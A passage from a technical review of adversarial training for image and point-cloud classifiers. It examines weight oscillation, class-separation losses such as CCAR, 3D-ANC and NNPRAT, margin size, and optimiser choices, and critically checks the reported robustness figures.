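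Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and ε is 0.02. If its weight is positive, the attack moves the positive class's mean to −0.01 and the negative class's to 0.01. The feature now points to the wrong class, so the trainer's best response is a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the next attack moves the positive class's mean to 0.03, and the trainer's best response is a positive or zero weight. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if ε is at least as large as its mean, and prove that the weight of such a feature cannot have the same nonzero sign in two successive rounds.

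This alone doesn't prevent convergence, because the weights could shrink to zero as they change sign. To rule that out, Balcan and colleagues assume data with one strong feature, which equals the correct label with probability p, and many weak ones, whose means are less than half of ε. All features are independent once the class is known. In the simplified version of their theorem, training fails to converge if

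p < 1 − ½ (σ/M + λ/(2M²)) − ½ σ√(2/λ)

where σ is the largest standard deviation of any feature, assumed to be at least 1, and M is the square root of the sum of the squared means of the weak features. For example, 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.1 give M = 10. With σ = 1 and λ = 8, the condition holds for any p below 0.68. The strong feature is then unreliable enough, and the weak ones numerous enough, that the trainer keeps using the weak ones.

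Under this condition, the weak features always receive at least a fixed share of the total squared weight, and the length of w can't approach zero. The weak features' weights must keep changing sign or moving to and from zero, so w never settles. However, the guaranteed share can be tiny, and in the example with ε = 0.25 it is less than 0.05%. The theorem proves that w keeps moving, but not that it has to move much.

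In an experiment with 2,000 features, p = 0.7 and λ = 0.01, training by alternating responses produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, and its weights kept fluctuating. These settings don't meet even the full version of the theorem's condition. The result therefore doesn't test the theorem, but it suggests that the problem also occurs outside the conditions of the proof.

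### The cure

The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its mean zero in both classes. The feature then no longer helps the trainer, who gives it zero weight, so the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all the non-robust features.

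They also proved that a change to the training procedure, which they call optimal adversarial training, produces a classifier that ignores these features. Instead of computing an attack and then keeping it fixed while w changes, it puts the attacker's best response into the loss:

max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε||w||₁) + (λ/2)||w||²

Here ||w||₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Every weight now carries a penalty proportional to ε, and for a non-robust feature this penalty is at least as large as the feature's average benefit. With the 2,000 features, this method reached about 70% accuracy on both clean and attacked data, which the strong feature can achieve alone when p = 0.7.

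Balcan and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST, with five gradient steps per round and a perturbation limit of 64/255. After ten rounds, optimal adversarial training had about 80% robust accuracy, compared with 20% for the alternating method. The alternating method's weights changed almost three times as much from round to round.

When they took only one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. Two steps per round reduced the alternating method's robust accuracy by about 10 points, and three steps by almost 20. Balcan and colleagues call the result for one step surprising, but the formulas explain it. For a point with a positive loss, the gradient of the first part of the loss is

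−y x + ε · sign(w)

in both methods, as long as the attack is fresh. The first step is therefore the same. The methods differ only from the second step on, when the alternating method is still using an attack designed for the old weights.

Standard adversarial training of deep networks computes a fresh attack for every update, so it resembles the one-step version much more than the game in the theorem. The proof therefore doesn't show that standard training oscillates. Weights can still move back and forth, because an update of finite size can move a weight past zero and the next can move it back. Extragradient steps and weight averaging can damp this movement. The cure is also harder to apply to deep networks, because no simple formula gives their worst attack.

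### Movement of the class means

In the game, only the boundary and the attacked data move. The features are the inputs themselves, with no encoder to change them, so the means of the clean classes stay fixed. The means of the attacked classes move back and forth. In the numerical example, the positive class's attacked mean alternates between −0.01 and 0.03, and the negative class's between 0.01 and −0.03, so the two classes keep switching sides. This resembles the oscillation that Xie and colleagues describe, but the attacker causes it by responding to a boundary that the trainer keeps reversing.

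In deep networks, the encoder can also move the class means. Papyan and colleagues found that the means approached a simplex over long runs of ordinary training. Su and colleagues found the same in adversarial training, where the angle between clean and attacked means rose and then fell. These measurements show the classes settling into a stable arrangement over many epochs, but they can't rule out small oscillations from one update to the next.

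The sharing of features between classes that Wei and colleagues measured also drifted gradually rather than oscillating. Over 200 epochs, it rose until the network was most robust and then fell. Heat maps of important image regions suggest what changed. For one image of a car, the most robust network relied on the whole car, including the wheels, while the final network relied on the roof alone and misclassified the attacked image. The sharing score depends on the classifier's weights as well as the embeddings, so it can change even if the class means don't move.

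Robust accuracy for individual classes is even less direct evidence of oscillation. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracks it over training on six data sets. The largest gaps between classes reached 40 to 50 percentage points on data sets such as CIFAR-10, and up to 80 points on ImageNet, where the gap grew during training. Accuracy alone can't show whether a class lost robust accuracy because the boundary moved towards its images, because the encoder moved their embeddings, or because the attacks became more effective.

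To test Xie and colleagues' account, researchers could train DVSP with and without perturbed images, keeping everything else the same, and record the angles between class means after every update. These angles don't change when the encoder rotates all the embeddings together. If the account is right, the angles should repeatedly widen and narrow in the run with perturbed images, and the swings should shrink as the classes move apart. If perturbed images only require more room, the angles should widen without these swings. Ordinary training is noisy, so the angles would sometimes reverse direction in both runs, and only a clear difference between the runs would be evidence of oscillation.

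## Training experiments that push classes apart

DVSP both widened the angles between classes and trained on perturbed images. Other researchers have separated the classes through the training loss alone, without attacked images. This takes much less compute than adversarial training, which generates an attack for every update. But such a loss acts on the embedding, and the guarantee m/L also depends on how steeply the encoder responds to the pixels.

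### A block of coordinates for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, reserve some coordinates of the embedding for each class. With 512 coordinates and 100 classes, every class gets five, and 12 are left over. For an image of class y, let O_y be the set of coordinates that don't belong to y. CCAR adds this penalty to the usual loss:

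(λ / |O_y|) · Σ h_j², summed over all j in O_y

where h_j is the j-th coordinate of the embedding and λ, set to 3, is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when an image uses only its own class's coordinates. The embeddings of different classes are then at right angles, which is close to the widest equal angle that 100 classes allow (90.6 degrees).

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, the first for cats and the second for dogs. A cat at (3, 1) has a penalty of λ, and a cat at (3, 0) has none. If the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the boundary between the classes is the diagonal, about 2.1 from the cat at (3, 0). Samanta and colleagues' certificate is also a distance from an embedding to the boundary, so it covers only changes to the embedding.

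They also prove that if random noise spreads evenly over the coordinates of the embedding, the block assigned to each of the C classes receives only about 1/C of the noise's energy. The chance that any one block receives much more than that shrinks exponentially as the embedding grows. An attacker, however, can concentrate the change in a single block, and even random pixel noise may not be evenly spread after it passes through the encoder.

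The penalty separated the classes. On CIFAR-100, the Fisher ratio was 2.44 with CCAR and 0.77 with the ordinary loss. Samanta and colleagues ran the attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 40% of the training labels corrupted. The CCAR network was more accurate than the ordinary one under Gaussian noise and FGSM, but the two were about equal under 20-step PGD.

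Even the gains under noise and FGSM may have little to do with margins. CCAR makes training less sensitive to wrong labels. At 40% label noise, a linear classifier trained on its embeddings reached 80.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 76.2% for ordinary embeddings. That lead of about four points could persist under a weak attack even if the attack reduced both accuracies equally. The PGD result is harder to dismiss. It suggests that any gain in feature margin was offset by an encoder more sensitive to input changes, or lay in directions that the attack didn't have to use.

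### Centres that move apart

The idea is older than CCAR. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because different classes lie close together in the embedding. They gave each class k a trainable centre c_k and added this term to the usual loss:

||z − c_y|| − (1/(C − 1)) · Σ ( ||z − c_j|| + ||c_y − c_j|| ), summed over all j ≠ y

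The part before the minus sign pulls an embedding z towards the centre of its own class. The rest pushes z away from the other centres and pushes the centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at three depths of a ResNet-110, using small side branches for the earlier layers.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.03, or about 8/255. PGD took ten steps.

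| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 90.8% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Separation at one late layer | 91.1% | 47.0% | 13.6% |
| Separation at three depths | 90.5% | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| Separation at three depths, with PGD adversarial training | 91.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% |

As with CCAR, the separation loss looks much better under the one-step attack than under PGD. The PGD attack was itself weak, because each step was a tenth of the limit. Ten such steps are just enough to reach the edge of the permitted set from the clean image, which leaves little room to correct a step in the wrong direction.

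Mustafa and colleagues checked for hidden gradients. When they attacked the combined loss, including the separation term, accuracy fell only slightly, to 27.1% without adversarial training and 44.8% with it. They also found that PGD did more damage than FGSM, that attacks computed on the network itself did more damage than attacks transferred from another network, and that very large perturbations reduced accuracy to zero. These checks can expose a network whose gradients are useless, but a network can pass them all even if its gradients still lead PGD to miss adversarial examples for many images.

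If every embedding sits on its class's centre, the formula's separation term equals minus twice the average distance from that centre to the others. Doubling all embeddings and centres doubles this distance and lowers the loss, although the classes are no better separated relative to their size. The term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by enlarging the embeddings unless something, such as a penalty on large weights, limits their size. Large embeddings tend to produce large logits, which can leave PGD without a usable gradient. Croce and Hein found nearly every defence they re-tested weaker than originally reported, so 27.2% is best read as an upper limit.

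Rescaling also undermines the theoretical argument for the method. Mustafa and colleagues reason that if an attack can move an embedding by at most r, a gap of more than 2r between the classes keeps them apart. But r depends on the encoder, and doubling every embedding doubles both r and the gap.

In their own comparison, adversarial training worked better than the separation loss alone. Under PGD with perturbations limited to 0.02, accuracy was 39.3% with the separation loss, 48.5% with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and 58.5% with both. The combined network trained on perturbations of varying size, up to 0.05, so the separation loss may not account for all of the improvement over adversarial training alone.

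### Centres fixed in advance

One way to stop the embeddings from growing is to choose the centres before training and never move them. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does this with the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, which is proportional to

||z − μ_y||²

where μ_y is the preset centre of the correct class. The centres are as far apart as their length allows. This loss can't fall below zero, and an embedding that overshoots its centre raises it again.

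A network that minimises this loss perfectly would put every training image at a corner of a simplex, much as neural collapse does. The paper argues that clustering each class more tightly improves robustness. Su and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because PGD still reduced the accuracy of their collapsed networks to zero.

In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report far better results from a similar idea. They studied networks that classify point clouds, which describe an object by the three-dimensional coordinates of points on its surface. They replaced the trainable classifier with one whose weight vectors form a simplex, and trained the encoder to align each embedding with the vector of its class.

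Their main data set, ModelNet40, makes this difficult. It has about 900 chairs but fewer than a tenth as many bowls, and some of its 40 classes, such as desks and tables, look nearly the same. Huang and colleagues therefore let the whole simplex rotate during training, which leaves the angles between classes unchanged. They also added the loss

−cos(z, m_y) + cos(z, m_k)

where m_y is the mean of the correct class and m_k is the nearest mean of another class. For PointNet, one of three architectures they tested, the simplex classifier alone raised average accuracy under attack from 39.5% to 77.6%. The additions brought it to 78.8%, and also improved accuracy on clean objects.

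Huang and colleagues used nine published attacks, which move, add or delete points. Their headline results average five of these. Such an average can be misleading, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. AutoAttack applies a stricter test, counting an image as robust only if all of its attacks fail on that image. The table compares the averages with the accuracy under the most damaging of the nine attacks. Its last column gives the highest such accuracy among the seven other defences in the study.

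| Network | Undefended, average of five | 3D-ANC, average of five | 3D-ANC, worst of nine | Best other defence, worst of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.5% | 78.8% | 53.0% | 23.5% |
| DGCNN | 27.2% | 80.9% | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| PCT, a transformer | 47.5% | 77.3% | 24.6% | 33.9% |

By this measure, 3D-ANC's lead on DGCNN shrinks from 34 points to about nine, and on PCT another defence, PAGN, does better. For all three networks, the most damaging attack on 3D-ANC limits the directions in which points can move so that the object keeps its shape. It left DGCNN with 28.4% accuracy, while IFGM, a simpler gradient attack, left it with 84.3%. The clipping limit was 0.08 for the shape-preserving attack and 0.5 for IFGM. If both limits measure the same kind of distance, IFGM failed to find many damaging perturbations that were well within its limit.

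None of the nine attacks was designed for the simplex classifier. 3D-ANC also removes outlying points before classifying an object, and an attacker who knew about this filter could avoid creating such points. The filter doesn't explain the gain by itself, because adding it to the ordinary DGCNN raised average accuracy only from 27.2% to 31.4%.

Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between the silhouette score and average accuracy under attack, across nine versions of PointNet. Accuracy was between 25% and 45% for the five versions without a simplex classifier, and between 71% and 79% for the four with one. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between these two groups, which also differ in their training loss, so it can't show that better separation caused the higher accuracy.

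### Shrinking each class to a point

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023) found an even stronger correlation in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*. They inserted a linear layer before the classifier and added γ||z||² to the usual loss, where z is that layer's output. The penalty pulls all embeddings towards the origin, while the usual loss pushes different classes apart. With a large enough γ, each class shrinks to almost a single point, and these points all lie at about the same distance from the origin.

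Sbailò and Ghiringhelli measured separation by dividing each embedding's distance to the nearest other class mean by its distance to its own class mean, then averaging this ratio over all samples. The cat at (2, 0) is 5 from the dogs' mean and 1 from the cats' mean, so its ratio is 5. The average for all eight animals is about 6.

They measured robustness with DeepFool on 1,000 test images, dividing the norm of each perturbation by the norm of the image. For comparison, they trained networks with CosFace and ArcFace, two losses that require wider angles between classes, and with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

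| Training | Separation ratio | DeepFool distance | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.9 | 0.013 | 94.5% |
| CosFace | 3.7 | 0.018 | 94.6% |
| ArcFace | 5.5 | 0.019 | 94.6% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 11.2 | 0.028 | 94.6% |
| Latent point collapse | 299 | 0.586 | 95.0% |
| Latent point collapse, narrower layer | 360 | 0.731 | 94.8% |

Across all the trained networks, the separation ratio correlated with the DeepFool distance at 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 on CIFAR-100. If the distances were accurate, this would be the best evidence that separating classes makes a network robust, since none of these networks were trained on adversarial examples.

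But the largest distances are implausibly large. The input margins of two correctly classified images from different classes can't add up to more than the distance between the images. If the images are perpendicular vectors of equal length, they are √2 (about 1.41) times that length apart, so their average margin is at most 0.71 times that length. Photographs are rarely so unlike each other, and an image's nearest neighbour from another class is usually much closer. An average of 0.731 therefore suggests that DeepFool failed to find nearer boundaries.

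DeepFool's linear approximation makes this likely because it relies on the slope at the image. Suppose the gap between two logits is 4 and its slope at the image is 0.1, but the gap drops sharply to zero at a distance of 1. DeepFool estimates the distance as 4/0.1 = 40, moves the image that far, and reports 40 instead of 1 because the prediction has changed. Shrinking whole classes to points could easily produce such flat areas with steep edges. Tighter collapse would make DeepFool overshoot further, which alone could produce a strong correlation.

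Sbailò and Ghiringhelli also argue that the collapse limits the network's Lipschitz constant, because all the embeddings stay near the origin. This doesn't follow, since a function with a small range can still change steeply. They also invert the guarantee, stating it as proportional to the Lipschitz constant and inversely proportional to the margin. It is actually proportional to the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, so shrinking all the embeddings reduces both quantities by the same factor and leaves the guarantee unchanged.

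The differences among the other losses look more plausible. Networks trained with those losses had a larger DeepFool distance when their separation ratio was higher, but the best only doubled the ordinary network's distance.

### Pulling clean and attacked embeddings together

Adversarial training teaches the network the correct label of an attacked image but doesn't specify where its embedding should be. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* added a term for this in 2017, called the pivot loss:

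λ₂ · ||z_adv − z||²

where z is the embedding of the clean image, z_adv that of its attacked copy, and λ₂ the weight of the term. When computing the gradient of this term, training treats z as fixed, so the clean embedding acts as a pivot towards which the attacked one should move.

On MNIST, one-step adversarial training without the pivot loss gave 60.2% accuracy under iterative FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Adding the pivot loss raised this to 88.9% and reduced clean accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.5%. A version that let both embeddings move reached 88.5%, so holding the clean embedding fixed made little difference.

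Training can reduce this term by shrinking the embeddings, which is the opposite of the weakness in Mustafa and colleagues' loss. In the earlier example, the attack moves the cat from (2, 0) to (−1, 0), a squared distance of 9. If the encoder divides all its outputs by ten, the squared distance falls to 0.09, but the cat still ends up on the dogs' side. Treating z as fixed doesn't prevent this, since the clean and attacked images pass through the same encoder.

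Plots of two-dimensional embeddings confirmed that the pivot loss made them shorter. On CIFAR-10, a higher λ₂ improved accuracy under repeated attacks but lowered it on clean images. Training diverged when λ₂ was above 0.3. The paper attributes this to embeddings of different classes eventually overlapping as they shrink. Shrinking all embeddings by the same factor wouldn't make the classes overlap, but the classifier would need larger and larger weights to tell them apart. If the embeddings shrank to zero, every class would be at the same point, which is called embedding collapse.

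A loss can discourage shrinking by comparing two distances. The triplet loss takes an attacked image, another image of the same class and an image of a different class, and penalises

max(0, d(z_adv, z_same) − d(z_adv, z_other) + α)

where d is a distance and α is the gap it demands. If all three embeddings move to the same point, both distances vanish and the loss is still α, so shrinking brings no reward, although triplet training can still get stuck in a collapse. Another solution is to divide all embeddings and weight vectors by their lengths, as CosFace does, so that the classifier compares only directions.

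### Removing the nearest wrong neighbour

In *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (NNPRAT), Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) focus on the class that each attacked image is likely to be mistaken for. They examined ten sample images in a digit classifier trained with FGSM and found that each image's nearest neighbours from other classes came mostly from a single class. The neighbours of a five, for example, were mainly eights. NNPRAT is meant to remove the part of an embedding that points towards such a neighbour.

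Singh and colleagues added a step to the MART variant of adversarial training. For every attacked image in a batch of 128, the step finds the nearest embedding from a different class, adjusts the attacked embedding, and computes the loss from the adjusted embedding. It does the same for the clean image. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks at 8/255. Squeeze training, one of the methods they compared theirs with, penalises differences between the perturbations that raise the loss and those that lower it. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

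| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.78% | 51.30% | 47.63% | 24.60% | 45.96% |
| TRADES | 82.41% | 52.76% | 49.37% | 24.71% | 49.51% |
| MART | 80.70% | 54.02% | 47.49% | 25.13% | 44.98% |
| Squeeze training | 83.10% | 54.62% | 50.50% | 25.61% | 50.54% |
| NNPRAT | 81.26% | 54.82% | 49.14% | 26.31% | 48.35% |

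NNPRAT was more accurate than MART in every column of the table, by 1.65 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. It had the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, but was less accurate than squeeze training and TRADES under AutoAttack. Singh and colleagues used the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy from each run, which may have favoured NNPRAT under PGD.

NNPRAT's advantage nearly disappeared in larger networks. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.33% for NNPRAT, 51.10% for MART and 53.54% for squeeze training. With a WideResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, NNPRAT was less accurate than MART on clean images (42.7% against 46.9%) and slightly less accurate under PGD (26.5% against 26.8%).

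Singh and colleagues also measured class separation on attacked CIFAR-100 images from ten randomly chosen classes. Projection removal raised the silhouette score from −0.008 to 0.009 and the Fisher ratio from 0.13 to 0.46. Both silhouette scores are close to zero, so the attacked classes were barely separated either way. Despite the higher Fisher ratio, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 was only 1.2 points higher than MART's.

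### A correction that changes only length

The formula that Singh and colleagues print doesn't remove the projection onto the neighbour. It reads

z̃ = z − λ · (⟨z, z*⟩ / ||z||²) · z

where z* is the nearest embedding from another class and ⟨z, z*⟩ is the dot product. The vector at the end is z, so the formula subtracts a multiple of the embedding from itself. Removing the part that points towards the neighbour would require

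z̃ = z − λ · (⟨z, z*⟩ / ||z*||²) · z*

With z = (2, 1), z* = (1, 2) and λ = 1, the dot product is 4 and both squared lengths are 5. The printed formula gives (0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than z but points in the same direction. The second formula gives (1.2, −0.6), which is at right angles to the neighbour z*. If the classifier compared only directions, as CosFace does, the printed correction would have no effect.

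It has almost no effect in NNPRAT either, because λ is 0.001. In the example, the embedding shrinks by 0.08%. The paper's theory applies the same formula to the logits, where it would reduce a margin of 4 to 3.997. The pseudocode divides by the length of z instead of the squared length, which makes the correction ten times stronger for a vector of length 10 but still leaves the direction unchanged.

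The amount of shrinking caused by the correction depends on how similar z and z* are, so moving them apart makes z̃ longer. For a correctly classified image, this usually lowers the loss, so the printed formula puts some pressure on training to separate neighbours. However, if z and z* are equally long, the gradient this adds with respect to z is at most about 0.1% as long as the ordinary one.

Singh and colleagues offer another explanation, proving that the correction lowers the Lipschitz constant of the last layer. Multiplying the logits by 0.999 lowers this constant but leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged. The network also can't apply the correction to new images, because finding a neighbour from a different class requires the image's true label.

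Tests with λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 make it even less likely that the printed correction produced the gain. Accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82% across that range. Clean accuracy peaked at λ = 0.001 and was about two points lower when λ was ten times larger or smaller. At 0.0001, the correction changes a typical embedding by only about 0.01%, so weakening it that far seems unlikely to lower accuracy by two points. Chance differences between training runs could explain the drop, or the code may compute something other than the printed formula.

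The experiments may also have used a different loss from the one printed. The printed loss adds the loss on clean images, multiplied by a weight β, to the loss on attacked images. Raising β from 1 to 7 would reduce the attacked images' share of the total weight from a half to an eighth, which should affect robustness considerably. Yet Singh and colleagues found that it hardly changed accuracy on clean or attacked images. They may have kept MART's more complicated loss, in which β has a different role.

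Some of the gain could also come from differences in training, since they took the other methods' scores from earlier publications. To isolate the correction, they would need to run the same code several times each with λ = 0, the printed formula, and the true projection. They don't report a run with λ = 0 or how much results varied between runs. Their CIFAR-100 results suggest that this variation matters. NNPRAT's accuracy there was 31.55% under PGD with 20 steps and 32.34% with 100 steps, although the longer attack should do at least as much damage. This 0.8-point difference is as large as NNPRAT's lead over MART under PGD on CIFAR-10.

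### Too much margin

Even a method that does enlarge input margins can enlarge them too much. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are 0.10 apart, and the attacker's limit is 0.04. A boundary halfway between them protects both. If training moves the boundary to 0.08 from the cat, the cat has twice the margin it needs, but the dog has at most 0.02 and is vulnerable. If the boundary moves a little further, the network misclassifies the dog even without an attack.

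Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed in 2022 to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by reducing excessive margin. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites their work and addresses the same trade-off. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) suggests that adversarial training increases margins in the directions of the attacks by more than robustness requires. As the perturbation size ε grows, more of the attacked training images cross the boundary and land among clean images of another class. A boundary that classifies these attacked images correctly can misclassify nearby clean images. The paper presents excess margin only as a possible reason for lower clean accuracy. It proposes pushing the boundary back slightly during training to keep it closer to that of an ordinary network.

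Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found that ordinary training increases the smallest margin, which helps accuracy, but reduces the average margin, which hurts robustness. They added a training term that rewards a larger average margin, which made the networks more robust.

These findings are compatible because an ordinary network has such small margins that almost any increase helps. Once margins are near the attacker's limit, however, the average becomes a poor target. For example, two images with margins of 0.05 each both withstand an attack of size 0.04. Changing the margins to 0.02 and 0.10 raises the average to 0.06 but leaves one image vulnerable. DyART avoids rewarding such excess by ignoring any margin above its threshold.

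Some of the lost clean accuracy may also be recoverable. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) studied methods that prevent robust overfitting, such as stopping training early, and noted that these reduce clean accuracy more than standard adversarial training does. They added training images called helper adversarial examples, which take little computation to produce during the attack. Clean accuracy rose without a loss of robust accuracy, so at least some of the loss in clean accuracy from these methods isn't necessary for robustness.

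## Experiments with optimisers and weight averaging

Methods such as NNPRAT try to separate classes by changing the loss function. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects which network training produces. If boundaries swing during adversarial training, a different optimiser might reduce the swings without a change to the loss function.

### Damping in a two-player game

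Researchers often study such swings in a simple game. One player chooses a number u to make the product uv small, and the other chooses v to make it large. The solution is the game's Nash equilibrium, (0, 0). If both take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time, the new values are

u − 0.1v and v + 0.1u

From (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), and the squared distance from the solution grows from 1 to 1.01. Every step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, wherever the players start, so they spiral outwards. After 100 steps, they are 1.64 times as far from the solution as at the start. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2021) shows that plain gradient steps diverge in such games at any step size, so a smaller step only slows the spiral.

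*Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces the extragradient method to Korpelevich's work of 1976. The method adds a trial step, in which both players move as before and compute their gradients at the new point. They then return to the old point and take the real step with the new gradients. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1), where the gradients are 0.1 for u and 1 for v, so the real step leads to (0.99, 0.1). The squared distance from the solution is now 0.9901. The players spiral inwards, and after 100 steps the distance is 0.61 times what it was at the start.

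Averaging also works here. With plain gradient steps, one full circle takes about 63 steps and ends 1.37 times as far from the solution as it began, but the average of the points along the way is only 0.06 away. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) combines averaging with extragradient steps.

Adversarial training resembles this game only loosely, because at each update the attacker searches for nearly the worst perturbation against the current weights instead of taking one small step. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. Under the theorem, if the loss is smooth enough, its gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

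The game is closer to adversarial training if v is limited to values between −1 and 1 and the attacker chooses the best v in every round. The attacker picks 1 when u is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the trainer is minimising the absolute value of u. Starting from 0.95, u falls by 0.1 per round until it reaches 0.05, then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever instead of spiralling outwards. The gap between these two values equals the step size, so a smaller learning rate narrows the oscillation, and averaging two successive values removes it.

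Extragradient steps don't help in this version. From 0.05, the trial step leads to −0.05, where the attacker picks −1, so the real step goes to 0.15. The next real step returns to 0.05. The best evidence for extragradient steps in deep networks comes from image generators trained against a second network that also changes gradually, a setup closer to the original game. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) found that extragradient steps made this training more stable, but did not test robustness to attacks.

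### Robust overfitting and learning-rate drops

If the weights swing by as much as the step size, cutting the learning rate should suddenly improve the network. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports such a jump in a repeat of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, with the learning rate cut after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling, which the paper calls robust overfitting.

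The table gives the highest robust accuracy under PGD reached during training and the robust accuracy at the end. The perturbation limits were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2, except on ImageNet, where they were 4/255 and 76/255.

| Data set | ℓ∞, best | ℓ∞, end | ℓ2, best | ℓ2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
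| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

A narrowing oscillation could explain the jump but not the decline. Smaller steps should damp an oscillation, but robust overfitting began after the steps became smaller. When Rice and colleagues tried schedules that lowered the learning rate more gradually, the accuracy curves were smoother but still declined, and none peaked as high as with sudden cuts. Robust overfitting therefore looks like a slow drift, as does the loss of shared features that Wei and colleagues measured late in training.

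Robust accuracy may also have been fluctuating at the end of some of these runs. The final values are averages over the last five epochs, and Rice and colleagues give a spread of 0.4 points for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks but 8.9 points for ImageNet. If this spread is the variation between epochs, robust accuracy on ImageNet was still changing a lot.

Rice and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training with early stopping matched the published result for TRADES (56.8% against 56.6%). The accuracy of TRADES fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when training continued. Penalties on the weights and the usual kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images did better at some epochs, but accuracy could still vary widely late in training. They chose the best epoch by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the best figures. They compared error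 rates and did not measure the distances between classes.

### Averaging the weights

Stopping early keeps a single checkpoint, the network's weights at one moment in training. Weight averaging combines many of them. A common version updates a running average θ̄ after every step:

θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ denotes the current weights and τ is a number just below 1. Training continues from θ as usual, and the final network uses the averaged weights.

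An exponential moving average of the weights damps fast swings more than slow ones. If a weight alternates between two values at every update, averaging with τ = 0.99 reduces the swing to 0.5% of its original width. An epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates with batches of 128 images, so a swing that repeats every two epochs takes 782 updates. Averaging with τ = 0.99 leaves 78% of that swing, while τ = 0.999 leaves 12%. Any such average follows a steady drift in one direction, with a delay.

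These figures apply to the weights. A network with averaged weights can be more accurate or less accurate than all of the checkpoints, so its accuracy isn't the average of theirs.

### Swings between classes

Overall robust accuracy can stay the same while accuracy on individual classes rises or falls. If the boundary between cats and dogs shifts towards the dogs, the model may classify more cat images and fewer dog images correctly under attack. A checkpoint with good overall accuracy might therefore have been saved when accuracy on one class was especially low.

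Zeming Wei and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with CFA (class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training). *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes how CFA adjusts the perturbation size and regularisation for each class during training, based on that class's robust accuracy on validation images. CFA also changes how training averages the weights, according to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025).

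Another remedy is to choose checkpoints differently. Following CFA, *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023) picks the checkpoint with the highest mean of average robust accuracy over all classes and worst-class robust accuracy. For example, a checkpoint with 50% average and 20% worst-class accuracy would score 35, while one with 49% and 26% would score 37.5. The rule would pick the second, which gives up one point of average accuracy to gain six for the worst class.

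Averaging and checkpoint selection can help a class whose robust accuracy fluctuates during training, but they help less if the class is always weak. *GF-Score* (2026) cites earlier work that found the pattern of class vulnerability to be systematic rather than random. If robust accuracy swings between 20% and 30% for cats and between 65% and 75% for cars, removing both swings would still leave a gap of about 45 points. That may be why several later methods change the loss or the attack for each class. These methods are evaluated by each class's robust accuracy, not by the distances between classes.

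### Perturbing the weights

A change in the weights does less harm if the loss is nearly flat around them. In *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2020) look for flat regions by minimising the highest loss within a small distance ε of the current weights. For each batch, they move the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, compute the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

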